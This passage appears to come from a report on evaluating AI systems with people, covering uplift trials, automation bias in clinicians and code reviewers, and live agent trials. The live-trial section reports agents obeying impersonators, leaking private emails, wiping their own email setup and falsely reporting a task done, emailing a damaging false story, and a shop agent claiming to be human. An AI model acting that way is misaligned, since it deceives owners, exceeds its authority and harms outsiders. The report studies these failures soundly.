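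The control group is harder to reuse because people's ordinary tools also change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI-generated answers, so a group with only internet access may be using AI as well. Hong and colleagues blocked language model websites and AI summaries in search results. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in their internet group reported occasionally using AI tools for the study. If researchers block AI that most people now use every day, they measure the full effect of AI but no longer compare it with what people would ordinarily do.

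A self-updating meta-analysis such as *AutoAnalysis* can add a trial soon after publication, but it accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so peer review still delays each trial's inclusion.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to avoid a full trial of every model. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how the uplift ratio U changes with benchmark scores, in a formula such as

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

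where each B is a new model's score on a benchmark and each β is the weight that past trials suggest. A developer could then estimate U within hours of running the benchmarks. Measuring the person and the system together in every trial, with the same three conditions, would make results from different models easier to combine.

The proposal has little data behind it so far. The framework's review lists nine public evaluations of harmful uses, and four of them provide no figures for calculating U. The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed. In the laboratory trial it was 0.79, but it would have been 1.97 if two people in the internet group had finished instead of five. If nobody in that group had finished, it would have been infinite, which the framework treats as a sign that AI has made something newly possible.

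The medical trial is a more direct reason for doubt, because models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. Benchmarks chosen to predict uplift might work better, though nobody has shown this yet. The framework would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. If the prediction is too low, a developer could skip the trial that would have revealed the error.

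## Studies of people who supervise AI systems

Many companies rely on a person to stop an AI system's mistakes, and a test of such a system has to include that person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

### Four steps of supervision

A supervisor has to notice an error, understand it, decide to override the system and act before the harm occurs. She can fail at any of these steps, and each needs its own measure.

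| Step | Possible failure at the furniture shop | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supervisor does not see that the photograph shows a different table | Detection rate (share of wrong actions she flags) and false-alarm rate (share of right actions she flags) |
| Understand | She sees the mismatch but assumes the photograph is old | Share of flagged errors that she explains correctly |
| Decide | She knows the order number is wrong but approves the request to clear her queue | Share of wrong actions she overrides, and share of right ones |
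| Act in time | She cancels the order after the supplier has shipped the table | Time from error to intervention, compared with the time before the harm becomes irreversible |

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a supervisor who rejected every request would catch every error. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, combines the two as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

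where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that she is better at telling wrong requests from right ones.

Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of wrong requests and stops 5% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 2.93. A year later she catches only 60% of wrong requests. If she still stops 5% of right ones, her d′ has fallen to 1.90. She has become worse at telling wrong requests from right ones, and shorter shifts or a clearer screen might help. But if she now stops only about 0.4% of right requests, her d′ has not changed. She can tell the difference as well as before but wants more evidence before she stops a request, so the shop might do better to remind her of the consequences of missing an error.

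### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

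| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so some of the gap may be due to right suggestions helping radiologists as well as wrong ones misleading them.

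Eye tracking in another mammography study suggests that some errors begin when readers fail to notice a cancer. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and their eyes rested on the images less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

False alarms from an AI system can also mislead people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers called it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

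Doctors who use language models make similar mistakes, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice to which the researchers had added serious clinical errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Both groups had access to the model, so the trial measured the effect of errors in the advice but not whether the physicians would have done better without it.

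*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compares doctors' answers before and after they saw advice from CORA, a language-model assistant that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answer and citations, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

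The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians did better with CORA than alone but worse than CORA did by itself, so they did not achieve complementarity. They also answered every question first alone and then with CORA, so part of the gain may have come from considering the question a second time.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. When they judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own in 8 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they kept it in 23 of 25. The citations may have persuaded them, but physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing might have been more inclined to see support in its sources. Randomly showing or hiding the same citation would distinguish these explanations.

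Rates of automation bias depend heavily on which cases researchers count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of 7% among pathologists who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, but the 560 include assessments where the advice was right and so could not have misled anyone. By the same method, the rate for the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues would be 17 in 736, or 2%. Their rate was 17 in 48, or 35%, when counting only cases where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement.

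### Assistance that worked well

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a more successful arrangement. In this randomised crossover trial, pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32, and only 12 met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Accuracy improved more often than it fell.

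As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI made a suggestion, and a person who had seen it made the diagnosis. The main difference was that the lung model was wrong in 2.3% of cases, whereas the simulated mammography product was wrong in 30% of cases after the first ten. Pathologists who accepted all of the lung model's suggestions would still have been right nearly 98% of the time.

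Dividing the work differently could offer protection without requiring such an accurate model. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI in screening. The AI can replace one of the two radiologists who normally read each image, sort images by risk before a radiologist reads them, or advise a radiologist while she decides. If the AI replaces one radiologist and the other does not see its result first, its mistakes cannot influence her initial judgement. Sorting by risk can influence a radiologist indirectly, because she may unconsciously change how readily she calls an image suspicious when her list contains more cancers than usual.

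An AI system can also check a person's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI auditor's errors are mostly unrelated to human lapses of attention, so even an imperfect auditor can improve safety. If the supervisor catches 80% of wrong orders and an independent AI checker catches 70%, together they catch

1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94%.

But if she relies on the checker and her rate drops to 40%, together they catch only 82%, barely more than she used to catch alone. The paper's argument is based on reliability theory, and the benefit depends on whether people stay alert once they know there is a checker.

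Asking for the AI's opinion only after a person has given their own may not be enough to make the two together better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with the AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Checking an agent's code and actions

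In medical studies, the supervisor usually judges one suggestion at a time, but a coding agent may change a whole program, and its work can look finished when it is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed them but contained a silent defect. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The table shows how far participants got with these defects.

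| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between cases where participants did some extra checking and cases where they checked the right thing. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a nonzero balance. Asking people to check more would therefore have helped little unless they also knew what to look for.

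Confidence was a poor guide to success. Of the 43 failures, 34 (79%) had a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The tasks were short and artificial. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) raise this problem about controlled research on oversight in general, but they found similar habits in their own work with developers. The developers tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent would do what its plan said.

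A better display might help people find errors in a long record of an agent's actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this with a web-browsing agent. Their new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant step. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

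Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but detection did not improve. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. With the new design, people found errors in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks next to requirements contributed, because the agent sometimes ticked a requirement it had not met. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in detection.

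### When errors are rare

In these experiments, errors were far more common than a company would accept from a deployed agent. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 2% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the 200 errors misses 20. If she becomes less vigilant and catches only 60%, she misses 80, even though the agent makes the same number of errors.

Falling vigilance can cancel out an improvement in the agent. If a new version halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, but the reviewer relaxes and her detection rate drops from 90% to 60%, she misses 40 errors in 10,000 outputs instead of 20. She would have to catch at least 80% of the new version's errors to miss no more than before.

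False alarms give a reviewer a reason to relax. If a reviewer checks 10,000 actions, catching 90% of the errors and wrongly stopping 5% of the right actions, a 2% error rate leads to 180 justified stops and 490 unjustified ones. At a 0.1% error rate, she makes 9 justified stops and about 500 unjustified ones, and may reasonably conclude that actions that look wrong are usually fine.

According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), it is well documented in older kinds of monitoring that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch grows longer. There is much less evidence about AI agents. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. This is consistent with the idea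 that a single success can make people less vigilant.

However, the group with a correct task in between had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Another percentage in the paper implies 14 fixes across these 35 tasks rather than 13, and one miscounted case would matter in a group with only one success. The study also didn't vary how often the agent made errors overall.

The medical results do not fit a simple rule that people overlook rare errors. Pathologists seldom made errors by following the lung model, though it was wrong in only 2.3% of cases, while radiologists followed many of the simulated product's much more frequent errors. The tasks and readers differed too much for this to be evidence against an effect of rarity, but it suggests that other factors, such as how easily a person can recognise the error, matter at least as much. A direct test would give reviewers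 the same agent with the same kinds of error at several rates.

### What military testers know about supervision

Military and industrial testers studied supervision long before language models existed. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and examined which of their assumptions hold for AI agents. According to the supervision research they draw on, an operator needs situation awareness, which means she perceives and understands what matters in the current situation. She also needs to know what the system will probably do next and where it tends to fail, and to have the authority and time to step in.

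Performance declines when one person has to monitor many vehicles, robots or agents under time pressure, so designers have to limit how many each person supervises. More automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it lowers operators' situation awareness and makes recovery harder when the automation fails. Operators whose main task is watching are slower to notice failures and need time to work out what has happened. In remote supervision, the time available is one of the strongest predictors of a successful takeover, and often matters more than experience.

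Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken the assumptions behind such tests. An operator can learn the limits of a machine that behaves the same way every week, but an agent with memory may act differently next month without any announced change, so training her once is not enough. Testers also lose the stable record of performance needed to judge whether she trusts the system too much or too little. Richard and colleagues identify the problem of supervision but don't assess methods for solving it, partly for this reason and partly because experiments on people fell outside their review. They explain why older results may not carry over to agents, but they don't measure how much worse supervision becomes.

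Richard and colleagues warn about relying on approval rates, which rise both when a system improves and when approval becomes a habit. If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect supervisor approves 98% of its requests and one who never looks approves 100%. They recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. Planting known errors would distinguish the two supervisors more clearly, because the perfect supervisor would catch all of them and the one who never looks would catch none.

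### Whether human oversight can work

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, doubts that requiring a human overseer gives much protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies and argued that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. The policies can therefore create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. He has since pointed out that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

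Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that oversight often fails but are more hopeful about redesigning it. Like Bainbridge, they argue that long use of automation wears down the skills an overseer needs. They want developers to build interfaces that make people pause at important points and help them regain situation awareness. They also want employers to train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them between jobs and give them practice in the underlying work. The position paper draws on earlier research and does not test the proposals together.

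The evidence for better interfaces is weak so far. The new design by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saved time but did not raise the detection rate. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment with clinicians in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. A better design is still possible, and few interfaces have been tested this way.

Results on training are mixed. A 20-hour course did not protect physicians from a language model's errors, although *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that AI-literacy training may increase the benefits of assistance. Feedback may be more useful. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants may also have improved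 through practice or because they now expected such defects. Skilled programmers did better, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern about preserving skill, since someone who can't judge the work gains little from a reminder to check it.

Research on other machines gives good reason to limit supervisors' workload, but studies of AI advice support such limits less directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. A company can also reduce the workload by choosing a different system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

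On this evidence, Green is right that the presence of a human overseer should not count as a safeguard by itself. But his remedy allows for oversight that passes a test, and Mitchell and colleagues' proposals could provide one. At the furniture shop, the manager could plant wrong requests without telling the supervisor which they are, and block any that she approves. Catching 14 out of 14 would suggest that she detects more than 80% of errors, since a supervisor who detects 80% would catch all 14 only about 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). If she missed one, she would have to catch 21 out of 22 for similar confidence. The manager would also have to spread out the planted errors, since a sudden cluster might put her on guard. With one planted error in every 80 requests and 40 requests a day, a test with 14 errors would take 28 working days. Errors would still be more common during the test than in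 ordinary work with an agent that fails once in a thousand requests, so her detection rate in ordinary work could be lower.

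## Trials in live environments

In a live trial, a system works with real accounts and people for a limited time and under observation. The trial is a step between laboratory testing and general release. The system's actions have real consequences, so an email sent to the wrong person is delivered rather than only logged, as it would be in a sandbox.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six AI agents and let other people interact with them freely (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and a memory that lasted from one conversation to the next. It could talk to people and other agents on the chat platform Discord, run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw, open-source software for running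 a personal assistant, connected all six to their tools. Each agent had an owner, the human operator who controlled its permissions.

Twenty AI researchers volunteered to probe the agents over two weeks, and the organisers encouraged them to break things. They found at least ten significant security breaches. The paper describes eleven cases in detail, along with five in which the agents resisted an attack.

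Many of the failures concerned who may give an agent orders. The agents did most of what strangers asked unless the request looked harmful, even when it didn't benefit the owner. One agent noticed when a researcher it had refused posed as its owner. But when the researcher tried again in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange, the agent accepted the false identity and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. This agent would have passed a test limited to the first conversation.

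Agents also disclosed information when the request was indirect. One refused to give out a social security number from an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when asked for the email instead. The details belonged to a person the researchers had invented for the test. Another agent gave a researcher with no authority a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

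In other cases, agents reported work they had not done. A researcher emailed one agent a made-up password and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after some urging it wiped its own email setup and reported that the password was gone. The message was still visible to the agent's owner in the mailbox on the provider's website, so a tester who relied on the agent's report would have wrongly recorded a success. The owner had to reinstall the agent's email by hand.

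Agents could also get stuck in endless conversations. A researcher told two of them to answer each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, a tenth of what each agent used in Anthropic's search for software flaws, so the cost was trivial, but nothing in the arrangement would have stopped the exchange. One of the agents had also set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely.

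This sort of trouble can also arise without an attack. In a later web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues describe an agent whose owner told it to check email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept replying to messages it had already answered, and fixing this took several days of changes to the instruction.

Some effects reached people who had not joined the trial. One agent published a report on its first week that named six researchers without asking them. In a test after the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as an agent's owner gave the agent a false and damaging story about a named person, and the agent emailed it to everyone on its mailing list.

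### What these cases can establish

Shapira and colleagues say plainly that they were not estimating failure rates. They chose cases that illustrate different mechanisms and did not document every failed attack, so dividing eleven failures by sixteen cases would give a meaningless number. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one found a way. If twenty people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking an agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

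1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A breach in such a trial can therefore happen even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. A real attacker can also keep trying, so a low success rate per attempt gives an owner limited reassurance.

The setup may have made failures more likely. According to the web version by Shapira and colleagues, the setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which state that the agents are not meant for several users and that strangers should not have direct access to their channels. An owner who followed this advice would have avoided some of the failures. Whether the setting is realistic, as described in the abstract, depends on how many people ignore the advice, which the trial did not measure. The trial also provides little evidence about agents acting on their own, because people started most of the actions.

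In one failed attempt, a researcher emailed two agents claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but they checked the story by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. They then treated each other's agreement as confirmation. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and relied on the same flawed check, so they would probably have failed together in a real takeover, which is the kind of correlated failure that theory predicts.

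The same two agents, both copies of one model, also showed how a second agent can help. When a researcher asked each of them separately to move a file, one refused and the other complied. They later discussed the request without being told to, and the more careful agent warned the other that the request looked like part of a pattern. They then agreed on a stricter policy.

### A shop in an office

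Anthropic's live trials dealt with ordinary business rather than attacks. In *Project Vend*, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs. Willison writes in a blog post, also titled *Project Vend*, that the agent's instructions were to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on the company's Slack.

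The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, recalls that employees talked the agent into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point the agent claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. These customers were technology workers who enjoyed finding its limits, and they probably exploited it more than ordinary shoppers would. But a public shop would also attract some people like them, who would have less reason to limit themselves to jokes.

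The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop made a profit in the second phase, though people could still manipulate it and it ran into legal problems. Anthropic had changed both the models and the tools, so comparing the phases can't show which change helped. Simulated vending contests can test each change separately, but they don't include an office of real customers acting on their own ideas.

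### A market where agents traded for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial that included a proper comparison. Sixty-nine employees volunteered to let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and Anthropic gave each a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and negotiated on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

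Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted. Participants learned which run it was, and that the models differed, only after answering a survey on all four. The table compares how people fared with Opus and with Haiku.

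| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median item cost $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is considerable. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference found for the same item, so much of it may come from Haiku buyers buying different items.

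Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they were at a disadvantage. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 preferred their outcomes with Opus. Statistical significance would have required at least 20. Even if 70% of all such people preferred Opus, a survey of 28 would have only about an even chance of detecting that preference.

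The fairness ratings have another weakness. Each model's deals averaged almost exactly 4 on a scale with "unfair to one party" at one end and "unfair to the other" at the other end. If those ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a model that got bad deals in both roles would still average about 4, because the high and low ratings would cancel out. It would be more useful to ask participants whether they thought their own agent could have got a better price.

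In Anthropic's trial, the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did. People who asked for hard bargaining did not get significantly better prices than people who asked their agents to be nice. A shop owner who noticed poor results might spend weeks rewriting instructions when the problem was the model. But the participants were colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies' agents would face much stronger incentives. One agent also invented details about having just moved house, and another bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he could have prevented if the agent had asked him first.

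### Three ways to test one application

Trials like these don't show whether a live test gives different results from a cheaper one, because *Agents of Chaos* had no fixed set of questions for comparison and Project Vend had no matching simulation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built such a comparison into a pilot evaluation. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. For example, an application that reveals a plot twist might also reveal private information.

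The pilot tested the applications in three ways. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules, and in field testing they used it for its normal purpose. Expert annotators judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) published example scores for three combinations of application and task, on a scale from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest).

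| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each of the three methods gave the highest score for a different application. The overall score in these examples equals the highest of the three, so each method determined one overall score. A developer who used only model testing would have thought the travel planner almost free of problems and the meal planner much riskier than people found it. NIST warns against comparing the applications, since they did different tasks, but the methods can still be compared within each application.

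The prompts may explain the meal planner's results. The fixed list had only eight prompts, including requests for burgers for someone with coeliac disease and for burgers that were "the more raw, the better". Field testers chose their own meals and may have asked for easier ones. The scores are also reported without margins of error, so a small gap such as 2.88 against 2.36 may be due to chance.

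Users and experts disagreed as well. In field testing of the television application, the risk score was 5.00 based on the testers' answers and 3.58 based on the annotators' labels. The testers found the application unhelpful and incomplete, but its score for revealing spoilers, based on their answers, was 0. It may have kept plots secret partly by saying too little. For the other two applications, testers saw less risk than the experts did, perhaps because people who ask for travel advice often can't tell when it is false.

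NIST's field tests only approximated real use, under conditions NIST describes as "pseudo-real world". Testers were told to suppose that they wanted to plan a trip, and they reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to take it. Nobody checked whether they went or whether details of the plan, such as a bus, were real.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, tracked what happened to patients after their visits. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a green signal means the notes look fine, yellow offers advice on a small problem, and red warns of a serious one. One clinician thought a baby boy had a cold until she saw a yellow box with advice to check his heart. She heard an abnormal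 sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by staff of Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the surveyed clinicians who had the tool said it improved their care. Such opinions are weak evidence by themselves, since METR's developers felt faster but were slower, but here they agreed with the error counts. According to the paper, the result depended on active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that simply installed it might see less benefit.

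*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a second trial, which measured patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI assistance and 51 without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and symptoms that did not clear up. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged that officers with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans.

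Patients did not measurably benefit. ReachMD and Michigan Public both report that the difference in treatment failure was not statistically significant, but they disagree on its direction. ReachMD gives failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease with the tool. These cannot both be simple comparisons of the two groups. A statistical adjustment for differences between officers or their patients might reverse the direction, but neither account mentions one.

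Assigning officers instead of patients was sensible, because an officer who learns something from an alert will use it with the next patient too. But it makes the trial less informative than its size suggests. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, which reduces the effective number of patients by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how similar their results are. Here m was about 94. If ρ were just 0.01, the factor would be 1.93, and 9,691 patients would provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones.

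Treatment failure is also rare. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At these clinics' enrollment rate, that would take more than three years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

The better grades are encouraging, but they may partly reflect more complete notes rather than better treatment. The physicians saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to fill in missing details. An officer who examined a patient just as well without the tool but wrote less down could therefore receive a lower grade. Better notes can help the next clinician, though that is a smaller benefit than better treatment.

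### Choosing a design

The table shows how the trials handled some practical choices. It treats only the first phase of Project Vend and the second Penda trial.

| Trial | Length | People affected | Limit on harm | Record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Two weeks, plus later tests | 20 volunteers and some outsiders | Owners could shut agents down | Chat and session logs | None |
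| Project Vend | About a month | Employees as customers | Bankruptcy if the balance fell below $0 | Slack messages and the shop's balance | None |
| Project Deal | One week | 69 volunteers | $100 budget | Slack posts, deals and a survey | Random choice of model |
| ARIA pilot | Single sessions | Testers | Low-stakes tasks | Conversations, expert labels and questionnaires | Three test methods |
| Penda | 12 weeks, with 14-day follow-up | Patients | Clinicians made the decisions | Medical notes and patient outcomes | Random choice of officers |

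How long a trial should last depends on which failures its organisers are worried about. An hour would have been enough to see an agent hand over emails to a stranger, but not to see a conversation run for nine days. None of these trials was long enough to show how a supervisor's habits change over a year. For the furniture shop, a month-long trial would cover several Saturday deliveries and probably a few returns, which a one-week trial could miss.

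A trial without a comparison group can reveal faults, but it can't show whether the system does better than what it replaced. The shop could choose at random which weeks the agent answers customers and which weeks its staff do. Switching by the week suits a shop with one supervisor better than splitting customers between two groups, because her attention to the agent's requests affects all the customers she deals with that day. The method has a drawback similar to Penda's, since twelve weeks of trading would give the shop only twelve units to compare, however many tables it sold.

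Consent is harder to arrange for people outside the trial than for its participants. The volunteers in *Agents of Chaos* knew they were in a trial, but people who received a false accusation by email did not. Letting the agent write only to addresses on an approved list would have kept that message inside the trial. In Project Deal, Anthropic had to conceal the comparison between models from its own volunteers to learn what they would notice, but it protected them by giving everyone the stronger model in the run with real goods. Patients at Penda did not see the tool, according to ReachMD, and depended on the clinician to judge its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* notes that Kenya's Ministry of Health had approved the earlier study there. Official approval gives some protection to people who can't easily refuse, though it does not replace telling them about the trial.

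*Agents of Chaos* also shows why organisers should decide in advance when to stop. Before the nine-day conversation, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one down. The exchange was harmless, as a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. There was no rule to prevent this shutdown or to end the later conversation before it had run for more than a week.

The shop could agree to stop its trial if at least three of the first 50 orders go wrong. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, this rule would end the trial by mistake 1.4% of the time. At a true rate of 10%, it would end the trial 89% of the time. This kind of rule suits errors that the shop can fix. If an error can't be fixed, such as sending customers' addresses to a stranger, a single case should end the trial. A live trial also needs limits that work without anyone watching, such as a cap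 on refunds, because even tests designed to stay closed have sometimes harmed outsiders.

Finally, the log has to cover events outside the conversation too. The agent that claimed to have deleted a password left a consistent chat record, and only the mailbox showed that the message was still there. The shop should compare what its agent reports with the supplier's orders, the bank account and the table that arrives. It should also record who started each exchange, which would have shown the alarmed owner that a person was keeping the agents talking.

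## Records of everyday use

Records of everyday use show people doing their own work rather than playing a role for researchers. They can show whether habits change over many months, but seldom why, because nobody randomly assigned people to different systems.

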